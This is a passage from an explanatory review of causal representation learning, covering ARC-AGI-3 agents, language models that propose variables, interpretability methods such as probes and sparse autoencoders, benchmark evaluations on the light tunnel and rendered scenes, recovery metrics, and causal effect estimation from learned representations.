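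This is strong evidence that a trained model can find useful variables in raw grids without a human list. But the games made this easier, because their designers built them from objects, simple geometry and basic physics, so a short list of suitable variables existed and resembled the lists that people use. The rules were also deterministic, and an agent could compare the grids before and after each action, which are much like the pairs of pictures that Brehmer and colleagues use to identify variables. Some games also let the agent undo a move. ARC Prize notes that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

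The notes must also often have left out something useful. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it kept only its notes and 98.6% when it also kept its hidden reasoning between turns. These scores do not show whether the model stored the missing information as separate variables or in some other form.

Much of the learning in these games happens outside the network's weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard using an open-source model on a single graphics card, without internet access. The agent used short series of actions to test its guesses about a game, and it kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Its weights were not trained on the test games. Agents like this name their variables only after they have started to play.

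### Language models that propose variables

Some researchers use this ability by having a language model generate candidate variables in words, then testing them on the data with a separate procedure. This is a middle position, since the variables are explicit but no person has to think of them first.

Chenxi Liu, Yongqiang Chen and colleagues developed an early version, COAT, in *Discovery of the Hidden World with Large Language Models* (2024). It starts with documents and one chosen outcome, such as apple reviews and the rating that each reviewer gave:

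1. A language model compares reviews that have different ratings and proposes factors that might explain the difference, such as sweetness.
2. A language model labels every review for each proposed factor.
3. A causal discovery algorithm tests which factors remain related to the rating given the others.
4. The method finds the reviews whose ratings the current factors explain worst, and the language model uses these to propose new factors.

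Suppose half of the apples get a high rating. Without further information, the uncertainty about a rating is 1 bit. If 80% of sweet apples get a high rating but only 20% of sour ones do, knowing whether an apple is sweet reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits. The reviews of sweet apples with low ratings and sour apples with high ratings might then suggest size as another factor. Suppose high ratings go to 95% of large sweet apples, 65% of small sweet ones, 35% of large sour ones and 5% of small sour ones. If all four kinds are equally common, knowing both size and sweetness reduces the uncertainty to 0.61 bits. A factor that does not reduce it further, such as the length of the review, would be discarded.

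A factor can pass this test without being a cause. Whether the reviewer recommends the apple to friends may predict the rating better than sweetness does, but it is more likely a consequence of liking the apple. The procedure looks for the outcome's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant for predicting the outcome. This set contains the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Labelling errors can add more variables. If the model often mislabels sweetness, the word "dessert" may help predict the rating even if it would be irrelevant given the true sweetness.

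Rajiv Movva and colleagues took a related approach in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). They extracted features from a numerical summary of each text, selected those that predicted an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and had a language model describe them. On real data sets, this produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as earlier methods. These findings are still only predictive, so showing that a kind of headline causes clicks would require an experiment or further assumptions.

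Zeng and colleagues apply a similar idea to systems that can act. Their program, Schema, has language models turn each ARC-AGI-3 grid into objects, variables and relations. The models then write the rules of the game as a computer program, test it against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% for the same model on its own. Part of this gain may have come from better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories.

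Schema can test its variables better than COAT can because it can act. If Schema has a wrong rule about a game, the rule soon leads to a wrong prediction after some move. COAT cannot learn from old reviews how an apple's rating would have changed if the apple had been sweeter.

### Reading variables out of a network

If a network has learned useful variables implicitly, researchers may be able to find them in its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates to produce an answer. A common method is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from these numbers. For instance, researchers trained a language model on moves in the board game Othello, and a probe could then predict the state of the board from its activations. But the researchers had chosen the 64 squares as variables in advance, so the probe could only find those.

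A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Richens and Everitt therefore put more weight on a second result from the Othello study. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match it, even when that board was unlike any in the training data.

An interchange intervention is a systematic version of this test. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think it first calculates S = a + b and then adds c. They can check as follows:

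1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, for which the answer is 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, and save the activations that they think hold S, which is now 9.
3. Run the first input again, but replace those activations with the saved ones.

If the activations hold S, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. If they hold c, it should answer 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer the proposed algorithm predicts. High accuracy is evidence that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

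A network rarely keeps a quantity like S in a single neuron, so researchers also need a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables. Most use linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if nonlinear maps are allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions some map can make any network fit any algorithm. In one experiment, they achieved 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on a grammar task with language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

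This is because a flexible map can identify the numbers and calculate S itself if the activations still distinguish between all the inputs. After the swap, it can return any activations that make the network answer 12. Sofia defended her causal model in a similar way, by deciding what counted as an intervention after seeing the result.

Restricting the maps makes the test meaningful again, but it is unclear which restriction is right. A linear map may miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Running the same test on an untrained network is a useful check, since a high score there would mean the map was too flexible.

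Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for variables without first proposing an algorithm. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a weighted sum of directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total size of the weights, so that only a few features are active at a time. The resulting features often have an obvious meaning, such as text about a particular city.

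Sparsity does not guarantee that these features are the right causal variables, however. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for colour (red or blue) and one for shape (square or circle). A sparse autoencoder with four features could describe these activations in two ways:

| Dictionary | Features active for a red square | Total weight |
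|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, square, circle | Red and square | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | Red square | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both reconstruct the activations exactly, but the second has the smaller penalty, so training would favour it even though it has no separate feature for colour.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many claims about the insides of language models go further than the evidence. They use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from the activations in one layer, this shows only that those activations contain information about refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the tested prompts. Neither result shows that researchers have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that it will work the same way on new kinds of prompt.

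Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions would reveal it, and which other explanations fit the same evidence. They also suggest borrowing methods from causal representation learning. One such method trains a sparse autoencoder on pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown respects. Under its assumptions, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary. But if the tone and topic of the texts always change together, it cannot separate the two. The variables that researchers can recover from a network therefore depend on how its inputs vary, as is also true of the variables recovered from photographs of the tunnel.

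Even a variable that a network clearly uses may not be a causal variable in the world. Posner and colleagues describe mixed results from biology. Sparse autoencoders have found features in protein models that correspond to known binding sites and structural motifs. But in models trained on the gene activity of single cells, internal circuits reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate which. In a separate study, such models did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of disrupting a gene.

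## Do recovery methods work on real measurements?

The theorems of causal representation learning describe what could be determined from unlimited data from suitable environments. In practice, researchers have to train an encoder on a limited number of recordings from real instruments. To test whether the methods still work, they need recordings whose true causal variables they know but withhold from the method.

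### Five settings and 60,000 photographs

The light tunnel provides such recordings, because the experimenters set its three lights and two filters. Gamella and colleagues used it to test one method from each of three families. They first ran each method on artificial data like that in the method's original paper, to check that their set-up worked.

The first was the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, which trains classifiers to tell environments apart. To meet its assumptions, the researchers drew the five settings from a linear causal model with Gaussian noise. They took 10,000 photographs without intervention and 10,000 under each of five interventions, each of which shifted the mean of one setting. The researchers gave the method all 60,000 photographs, labeled by environment, but not the settings.

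The researchers scored the result with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To calculate it, one correlates every learned number with every true variable, ignores the signs, and finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average. Suppose an encoder returns two numbers for the red and green lights, with these correlations:

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2 | 0.9 |
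| Green | −0.7 | 0.1 |

Matching red with the second number and green with the first gives an average correlation of (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.80, while the other matching gives 0.15. The MCC is the higher of the two, 0.80. Reordering the learned numbers, rescaling them or flipping their signs does not change it.

On the real photographs, the contrastive method's MCC was 0.285. A single correlation of that size would account for only 8% of a variable's variance.

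The researchers then replaced the camera with a simulator, a small neural network trained to generate the tunnel's pictures from the five settings. It always generates the same picture for the same settings. The MCC on these pictures was 0.891.

They also compared the learned graph with the true one by counting missing and extra arrows. A reversed arrow counted as two errors, and so did a misplaced one, because they made the method keep the correct number of arrows. The average was 2.0 errors on simulated pictures, or one wrong arrow, and 7.6 on real ones, or nearly four. Five runs from different random starting points returned very different graphs for the same real photographs. None of the 54 combinations of training settings they tried raised the average recovery score above 0.36.

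CITRIS, the second method, learns from sequences. The researchers recorded 100,000 steps in which the green light moved towards the previous level of the red light, the blue light followed the green, and the second filter turned towards or away from the first depending on whether blue or red was brighter. In 70% of the steps, the computer also set one control to a random value, and CITRIS received a label identifying that control. The method assigns a group of learned numbers to each control. The score is R², the share of a control's variance that a flexible predictor can explain using the numbers in a group.

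| Method and measure | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive, errors in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, average R² for a group's own control | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for a different control | 0.620 | 0.636 |

On average, a group of latent variables in CITRIS explained only 9% of the variance of the control it was supposed to represent, while at least one group explained 62% of the variance of a different control. CITRIS had extracted some of the information about the controls but encoded it in the wrong group.

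The third method, which Dingling Yao and colleagues published in 2024, looks for what several views of the same situation share. One view was the photograph. Another combined the lamp's electric current with four light-sensor readings, which depend on the three lights but not on the filters. Two more views were readings of the filters' angles.

This method recovered the light settings from the first two views, even though different settings can produce similar sensor readings, violating one of the method's assumptions. It failed to recover either angle from a photograph and an angle reading, which is surprising because the reading is practically the angle itself. The encoder for the readings passed the angle on correctly, but the encoder for the photographs did not learn to extract it. When the researchers trained that same photograph encoder with labels, its R² for the angles was 0.993,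 which shows that the network is able to extract them. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the lights may have been easier because a colour photograph already stores red, green and blue separately.

### Wrong assumptions and failed training

A method can fail because the data violate its assumptions, or because training does not find the encoder that its theorem describes. Gamella and colleagues used a simulator to separate these explanations. The contrastive method did well on simulated pictures, so they attribute its failure on real ones to the real mixing function. The method assumes that a picture is an exact function of the settings. In the tunnel, however, the lamp switches on and off 2,000 times a second, the camera adds noise, and the filters change the strength of both disturbances. This noise may hide the small differences between environments that the method has to detect.

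This explanation is plausible, but the simulator also blurs fine reflections from the filter frames, so the real and simulated pictures differ in more than noise. Adding only realistic noise to the simulated pictures would show how much of the drop the noise causes.

The other two methods did about as badly on simulated data, so camera noise cannot be their main problem. The researchers checked that training had reduced the loss and tried many training settings, but they could not rule out that a different network or more data would have helped. For users, this is almost as discouraging as a violated assumption, because the output doesn't show which change to make.

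The test is limited because a computer program imposed the causal relations between the five settings, so only the mixing was real. It also included only one method from each family, chosen partly based on which teams had made their code available. Passing the test would not guarantee success elsewhere, but failing it is more informative because most real systems are harder than a lamp with two filters.

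Gamella and colleagues have softened their claims since publication. In the conference version, they wrote that the tunnel "satisfies the core assumptions" of causal representation learning and that the methods "all fail to recover" the causal factors. After discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multi-view method, and his colleagues, they revised this to say that the tunnel satisfies the "basic problem setup" and that the methods "fail to consistently recover" the factors. They also clarified which measurements determine the settings uniquely and corrected a statement about R². The new wording is fairer because one method did recover the lights, and because the real photographs violate the contrastive method's assumption of noiseless mixing.

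No later method appears to have recovered all five settings from the photographs without labels. Later papers have mostly used the tunnel for other tasks. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts how a light sensor responds to the red light, but it starts from a table with named columns. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses the photographs but fits simple regressions to features from CLIP, an existing image model, and does not try to recover the settings.

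### Springs, magnets and a quantum system

Recent results on physical systems look much better. In *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning*, Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues (2026) prove a new theorem and report MCCs between 0.71 and 0.99.

The environments differ in which cases they keep. For example, someone might measure the stiffness of many springs with a noisy instrument and keep mostly those with readings near 3.5. Each environment has a target value for each variable and a level of strictness in selecting cases near that value. The log-ratio of the data's densities in two environments is then a weighted sum of the variables and their squares, with no products of different variables.

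For a single variable u, comparing two environments with a third might give, apart from constants,

r₁ = u² − u
r₂ = ½u² − 2u

The combination r₁ − 2r₂ equals 3u, a rescaled version of the variable. The analyst can find this combination without knowing u, because a plot of r₁ against r₂ is a parabola and the direction of its axis shows how to cancel the squared term.

For r variables, the theorem requires r + 2 environments. How strictly they select must vary separately for each variable, and the values they select for must vary in a way that the differences in strictness don't explain. The data then determine each variable up to order, scale and zero point. An earlier theorem required, for every pair of variables, an environment that selected on one but not the other. Duffy and colleagues drop this condition because the same physical quantities usually act in every environment. They also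 show how to find the number of variables from the data.

| Simulated system | What the encoder should recover | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Damped spring | Stiffness and damping | 0.895 in the selected environments, 0.708 in the unselected data |
| Ball hitting a rotating rod | Angular momentum and bounciness | 0.810 and 0.746 |
| Three models of magnets | How far the spins are ordered | 0.935 to 0.988 |
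| Schwinger model, a simple quantum field theory | Average electric field | 0.879 to 0.924 |

For the quantum result, the researchers tested generalisation by training the encoder on systems with 6, 8 and 10 sites and evaluating it on larger ones. It scored 0.917 on systems with 12 sites and 0.923 on systems with 14.

However, the highest scores come from the systems with only one variable to recover, where the MCC is a single correlation and the method does not have to separate variables from each other. For two of the magnet models, the degree of order is high at low temperatures and close to zero at high ones, and the researchers built the two selected environments from low and high temperatures. A recovered variable that only distinguished cold magnets from hot ones would therefore correlate strongly with the degree of order.

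The spring and the rod are harder tests because each has two variables, and their scores are lower. The researchers created the spring's environments by choosing typical values for quantities that the encoder then had to find. For the rod, they chose typical values for a quantity that determines one of the two variables. When they added noise to either of the two numbers learned for the spring, a second network could no longer reconstruct the spring's motion well. Both numbers therefore carry information about the motion, but this doesn't show that one is stiffness and the other damping, because the same thing would happen if each were a mixture of the two.

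The study used only simulated data. It is good evidence that the method can work when its assumptions hold. A useful next step would be to train the same encoder on video of a real spring.

### Rendered scenes with known variables

Rendered scenes fall between the tunnel and data generated by a formula, because they look complex but all their true variables are known. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides 24 such scenes, with about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos. They show people in rooms, falling and colliding objects, robots and traffic, and the number of variables ranges from 3 to more than 100.

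On three scenes with still images, an encoder trained with labels had an average MCC of 0.99. Four methods trained without labels averaged between 0.26 and 0.58. Five methods for video did worse, scoring 0.17 to 0.25.

Most of the methods ran on data that violated their assumptions, so these numbers need careful interpretation. The best method on images needs more than twice as many environments as variables that change between them, but it had only four camera views. When Chen and colleagues rendered a new version of one scene with enough views, the method's MCC clearly rose. Wrong environment labels hurt its performance more than having only one environment did. Two other methods are guaranteed only to recover groups of variables, not single ones, so a low MCC does not contradict their theory.

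The scenes contain no sensor noise, so the low scores have other causes, one of which may be the training task. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) kept a method's causal assumptions fixed and changed only the encoder's training task. Most recovery methods train the encoder to reconstruct its input. In a contrastive task, the encoder instead picks the right match for a recording from several candidates, such as the true continuation of a video.

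| Training task | MCC, robot video with 57 variables | MCC, images of a ball on a slope with 7 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the input | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Pick the right match | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Fill in hidden parts | 0.08 | 0.38 |

None of the theorems predicts these differences, since the causal assumptions are the same in every row. The scores are still far from 1, but they suggest that some of the reported failures were due to training.

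The most encouraging result on images comes from a simulated robot arm. In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) rendered the arm from two cameras, with two matched interventions on each of its six joints. Their encoder learned without labels. They then used 1,000 labelled poses to convert its six outputs into angles, with a typical error of between 7 and 27 degrees, depending on the joint. A specialised network trained on about 6,500 labelled poses did about equally well, with somewhat smaller errors on several joints. Training that network with labels for the whole data set reduced its errors to between 2 and 6 degrees.

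Acartürk and colleagues also tried continuous video, in which every movement of one joint disturbed the others and neighbouring frames were nearly identical. Here they tested only whether a chosen group of learned numbers contained the information about the joints, and no longer tried to separate the joints. The R² was about 0.6, compared with 0.23 to 0.33 without the causal part of the training. So the causal constraint helped on data that broke its assumptions, though for a more modest goal.

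### Faces and cells, where nobody knows the answer

Some studies use real photographs, usually from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities with labels for 40 attributes. Researchers pick four attributes, draw a causal graph over them, and check whether a method recovers it. In *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, a review of data sets, scores and the reproducibility of existing code, Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026) object that nobody has shown that these graphs are correct, including one in which a person's gender causes their eyes to be open.

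Sadeghi and Abd Almageed reject an arrow from age to baldness because some young people are bald. This objection is unconvincing, since a cause does not have to determine its effect. Their statistical objection is stronger. One popular graph implies that age and gender are independent, and another implies that gender and smiling are independent. Earlier researchers found clear dependence in both cases and discarded pictures until it disappeared. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed think that unrecorded common causes may explain the dependence. Either way, recovering such a graph shows only that a method matches someone's opinion about faces, on pictures chosen to fit that opinion.

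Biology provides data from real interventions on a large scale, because laboratories can disrupt single genes and measure the activity of thousands of others in each cell. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) trains latent causal models on such data. One test compares predicted and measured average gene activity for 112 combinations of two disrupted genes that were not in the training data.

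This is a demanding test of prediction, but it doesn't show whether a model has recovered the true causal variables. Suppose disrupting gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 3 units, disrupting gene B raises it by 1, and the effects add up. A model with the true causal variables predicts a rise of 4 when both are disrupted, and so does a model whose variables are mixtures of the true ones. No one has a list of a cell's true latent variables to check the two models against. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) also tests its method on real cells by how well it predicts the effects of unseen disruptions.

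### What a recovery score measures

When the true variables are known, whether a recovery method appears to work depends on the score used, and the usual scores can rate a method too high or too low. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested these scores in *Who Guards the Guardians?* by building encoders whose quality they already knew.

The MCC depends on the true variables as well as on the encoder. Take two variables z₁ and z₂ with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and an encoder that returns 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂. Both outputs are mixtures. For ρ of zero or more, the MCC is

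(2 + ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ)

which is 0.89 for independent variables and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. The encoder mixes them in the same way in both cases. Joshi and colleagues prove that the score of a mixing encoder approaches 1 as the variables become perfectly correlated, and they observed values of up to 0.97. Causal variables are usually correlated, so this affects most of the results above. Even the contrastive method's 0.891 on the simulated tunnel is no higher than the score of this mixing encoder on independent variables. The nearly correct graph is a reason to think that the method did better than that.

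The MCC can also be too low. An encoder that returned z₁³ and z₂³ would separate the variables perfectly, and most theorems allow such a transformation. But for independent Gaussian variables its MCC would be 0.77, lower than that of the mixing encoder. Using rank correlations would raise it to 1. The MCC can also be too low when an encoder spreads one variable over several outputs. If it represents an angle by its sine and cosine, neither output matches the angle well, although together they determine it.

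Lost variables are harder to detect. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit whose true variables are temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines the resistance, and voltage equals current times resistance, so an encoder that returns only temperature and current has lost no information. If the four variables were independent, an encoder that returned only two of them would lose half the information. The MCC is perfect in both cases because it averages only over the pairs it can match. In a test with ten independent variables, an encoder that returned just one of them still had an MCC of 1.

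R² would be about 0.1 for the encoder that lost nine of the ten variables, because it measures how well the learned numbers predict all ten. But a mixture that keeps all the information can get a perfect R², and the predictors in the experiments had trouble with variables that, like the voltage, depend on two others jointly. A third common score, DCI-D, measures whether each learned number matters for only one true variable. It drops almost to zero for some mixtures that preserve everything, but it can rise to 0.80 for a mixture when an encoder returns many more numbers than there are variables. One overview figure in the paper shows a perfect DCI-D for the encoder that lost nine variables, but the detailed results show DCI-D falling steadily as variables disappear.

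Random outputs can get a high MCC when there are few test samples. An encoder that returned random numbers had an MCC of 0.83 when it had half as many outputs as there were samples. The MCC expected by chance is roughly √(2 ln m / n) for m outputs and n samples, which is about 0.02 for five outputs and the 6,000 photographs in the tunnel's test set.

The choice of metric probably doesn't explain the failure in the tunnel. The same metric reached 0.891 on simulated pictures, so it can detect success, and correlations between the settings would tend to raise the score. The contrastive method did learn something about the settings, since its score of 0.285 is well above chance. On CausalVerse, the best image method had an average R² of 0.91 and an MCC of 0.58. Together, these scores fit the pattern one would expect from an encoder that keeps the information but mixes the variables.

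*The third pillar of causal analysis?* (2025) proposes another score, T-MEX, for evaluating a representation against its intended causal task.

### A more decisive experiment

The tunnel already has most of what a better test would need. It could run as follows:

1. Researchers fix the method, its training settings and the rule for choosing among trained models before anyone compares the output with the true settings.
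2. They train it on simulated pictures, then on the same pictures with increasing amounts of realistic camera noise, and finally on real photographs.
3. They take new photographs in which one control moves and the other four stay where they are.
4. They put the same photographs through a random encoder, a deliberately mixed one and one trained with labels.
5. They repeat the test on a device in which one hidden part physically drives another, so that no computer program has to impose the causal relations.

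The third step avoids the problem of correlated variables. When only the red light changes, only one of a correct encoder's numbers should change, after averaging over many photographs to remove the flicker. Repeating this for each control would also reveal any variable the encoder had lost, because no number would change when that variable did.

A method that passed on real photographs from both devices would show that recovery can work outside a simulation. If it failed only after the noise was added, the theorems would need to allow for noisy recordings. If it failed on clean pictures that met all its assumptions, the problem would be in the training. If it succeeded in the tunnel but failed on the second device, that would suggest a problem with the assumptions about how the hidden variables influence one another. No test on real recordings with known variables has yet examined those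 assumptions.

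## Can a learned representation give a correct estimate of an effect?

Suppose a recovery method passed all of these tests, so that each number its encoder returned corresponded to exactly one true variable. Most of the theorems would still allow each variable to be distorted by an unknown invertible function, such as cubing. Whether this makes an estimate wrong depends on the variable's role in the causal question.

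### A distorted outcome

In a hypothetical randomised trial, researchers film the patients and want to know how a treatment affects a health score that nobody has recorded. Every patient scores 2 without the treatment. With it, half score 0 and half score 3.5. An encoder recovers the cube of the score from the videos.

| | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | 2 | 8 |
| With treatment, half the patients | 0 | 0 |
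| With treatment, the other half | 3.5 | 42.9 |
| Mean with treatment | 1.75 | 21.4 |
| Average treatment effect | −0.25 | +13.4 |

The treatment lowers the average true score, but the effect estimated from the learned scores is a large benefit. Cubing keeps the patients in the right order and loses no information. But it stretches the gaps between high scores more than the gaps between low ones, so the patients who improved affect the average far more than those who got worse. Adding more patients would not correct the sign of the estimate.

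Even a change of units alters the estimated effect. If raising the red light's brightness by 1 raises the green light's by 0.5, and an encoder returns 3 times the red brightness and −2 times the green, the estimated effect is 0.5 × (−2/3), or about −0.33.

Some questions have the same answer on any scale. The treatment changes the distribution of the cubed scores exactly when it changes the distribution of the true ones, so researchers could still test whether it has any effect. They could also calculate the mutual information between treatment and score, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If half the patients were treated, this is 1 bit with or without the cubing, because researchers can always tell from a patient's score whether the patient was treated. But they can't tell from the mutual information whether the treatment helps. Somebody has to supply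 the scale for that, for instance by scoring some patients by hand.

Someone could also define the outcome as whatever the encoder returns, in the spirit of Jørgensen and colleagues' reply about arbitrary scales. Then +13.4 would be correct, but doctors have no reason to care about the average cube of a health score.

### A distorted confounder

Suppose the hospital in the kidney-stone study recorded the operations and their results but kept only scans of the stones. An encoder returns 7 for every small stone and −3 for every large one. The adjustment formula still gives an effect of 5.4 points in favour of open surgery, because 357 patients have a 7, 343 have a −3, and the success rates within these groups are unchanged. The formula uses the confounder only to sort patients into groups, and an invertible distortion changes the group labels while keeping the same patients in each group.

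Mixing several confounders can be harmless for the same reason. Suppose surgeons chose the operation by both stone size and frailty, and an encoder returned their sum and difference. Patients who match on both numbers also match on size and frailty, so adjusting for them removes the confounding.

However, the encoder has to separate patients with small stones from those with large ones. Suppose it misclassifies 10% of the small stones and 10% of the large ones, regardless of the operation and its result. Adjusting for its output then gives an effect of 1.0 point instead of 5.4, because each group again mixes small and large stones.

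The statistical method must also be able to handle the distortion. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and the treatment and the outcome each equal a confounder W plus noise, where W and the noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1. An analyst who has only W³ and adjusts for it in an ordinary linear regression estimates an effect of 0.29, compared with 0.5 without adjustment. A method flexible enough to learn the cube root would estimate zero.

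Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, study this problem for features from existing image and text networks. Training a network does not determine its features uniquely, because the next layer can undo any rotation of them. If the outcome depends on only one feature, it will depend on all of them after a typical rotation. This undermines methods that assume only a few features matter, such as the lasso, and methods that split the data on one feature at a time, such as decision trees.

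Schulte and colleagues think neural networks suit the task better, because a rotation does not change how smooth a function is or how many dimensions the data really vary in. With 30 such dimensions and only minimal smoothness, however, halving the error could still take about four billion times as much data, so they also assume that the function is built up from simpler ones. Their results require that the image or text contains everything needed for adjustment and that the features have kept it, which the analyst has to judge.

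### Learned variables as measurements

In *The third pillar of causal analysis?*, Dingling Yao, Shimeng Huang and colleagues treat the numbers an encoder returns as measurements of the true variables. They call a set of measurements causally valid for a formula, such as the adjustment formula, if replacing the true variables with the measurements gives the same answer. An encoder's measurements can therefore be valid for one question but not another.

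Their analysis also covers instruments. An instrument influences the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden causes with the outcome. If each unit of treatment T adds β to the outcome Y, an instrument I gives the effect even when hidden confounders are present:

β = Cov(Y, I) / Cov(T, I)

Replacing I with I³ multiplies both covariances by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as long as the denominator is not zero.

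| Role of the learned variable | Invertible distortion | Mixing with other variables |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment or outcome | Changes the average effect | Changes the average effect |
| Confounder | Harmless | Harmless if the analyst adjusts for the whole mixture and every variable in it is suitable for adjustment |
| Instrument | Harmless in the formula above | Harmful if the mixture includes a hidden confounder |

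Yao, Huang and colleagues propose the test-based measurement exclusivity score (T-MEX) to check whether a learned number measures only what it should. For each pair of a learned number and a true variable, a statistical test checks whether the two remain dependent given all the other true variables. T-MEX counts how many test results differ from the dependences the measurements are supposed to have, so a lower score is better.

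A simulation tested this with a hidden confounder and two other hidden variables, both consequences of the outcome. The encoder was supposed to return a number that depended only on the confounder. Its score could range from 0 to 3, and even a perfect encoder could average 0.1 rather than 0 because each test has a 5% false alarm rate.

| Encoder | Average T-MEX score | R² for the confounder |
|---|---|---|
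| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Fully trained, then mixed with the other two variables | 2.00 | 0.94 |

The error in the estimated treatment effect closely tracked the T-MEX score. Adjusting for the third encoder's output meant partly adjusting for consequences of the outcome, and R² was a much weaker sign of this problem than T-MEX.

They also trained 2,400 classifiers on the ant videos and examined those that were more than 80% accurate. A classifier failed the test if its predictions still depended on the treatment after accounting for the ants' true behaviour. Those that failed had larger errors in the estimated effect on average (p = 0.0047). The mildew model from earlier would also fail, because the spray's residue affected its predictions.

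But a representation can score well and still give a wrong estimate of the effect. The cubed health score would pass perfectly, because it depends only on the true health score. A classifier that wrongly flags 10% of healthy plants and misses 10% of diseased ones in both groups would also pass perfectly, although it would shrink a true effect of 20 percentage points to 16. Calculating the score also requires the true variables for some recordings, so people usually have to label them.

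### Confounders in a text

Learned representations are most promising for confounders, because confounders can be distorted and mixed without spoiling the estimate. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, developed an early method for doing this. They asked whether including a theorem makes a computer science paper more likely to be accepted. Papers on technical subjects need more theorems and may have different acceptance rates, so the subject is a confounder. The data did not list the subject, but the abstracts contained information about it.

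Veitch and colleagues train a language model to turn each abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. They train it to produce embeddings that predict whether the paper has a theorem (the treatment), whether a conference accepted it (the outcome), and which words were removed from the abstract. The analyst then adjusts for the embedding. They prove that if adjusting for the full text is enough to estimate the effect correctly, so is adjusting for an embedding that keeps everything in the text that predicts the treatment, or everything that predicts the outcome.

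In a test with real abstracts and simulated acceptance decisions, the true effect was 6 percentage points. The unadjusted estimate was 14 points, and the method's two estimates were 7 and 9. Embeddings from the same kind of language model without the special training gave −25 and −28. With the real decisions, the estimated effect of a theorem on the chance of acceptance was 21 points before adjustment and 16 to 18 points after.

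The estimate from real data depends on the assumption that the abstract contains all the confounding, which no data can confirm. If well-known laboratories prove more theorems and also have more papers accepted for other reasons, the abstract may not contain enough information about the laboratory to correct for this.

### When the embedding also contains the treatment

In that study, the treatment was a fact about the paper, recorded separately from the abstract. If the treatment is a property of the text itself, such as whether a product review is positive, a good embedding will contain it too. Adjusting for the embedding then removes overlap, as with the polite and rude emails.

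*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) proves a limit on how much overlap can remain. Let R be the error rate of the best possible classifier that predicts the treatment from the embedding. If a document's probability of treatment is between α and 1 − α, even this classifier gets it wrong with probability at least α. The share of such documents therefore cannot exceed R/α. For example, if the classifier is wrong about 1% of documents, at most 10% of all documents can have a treatment probability between 10% and 90%.

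Removing everything that predicts the treatment from a representation also removes the confounders needed for adjustment, because they predict the treatment too. In one simulation by Neubrander and colleagues, the true effect was 0.5 and the unadjusted estimate was too high by 0.11 on average. Erasing all linear information about the treatment from the representation left the same error. Their method instead hides the words that define the treatment, such as "loved" and "hated", before training the representation, which reduced the error to about 0.01.

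They also tested the method on real Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. With an approach by Gui and Veitch, only 2% to 6% of documents had an estimated treatment probability between 10% and 90%, compared with 87% to 98% when the words were hidden. The higher figures are partly a result of training, which also penalised probabilities outside that range. The smaller errors in the estimated effect are better evidence that hiding the words helps. For a yes-or-no outcome, it reduced the error from 0.15 to 0.03 with weak confounding and from 0.23 to 0.10 with strong confounding.

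Somebody has to supply the list of words. This is easier for positive reviews than for politeness, which can depend on the whole sentence. The hidden words may also carry information about confounders.

### Using a language model's own representation

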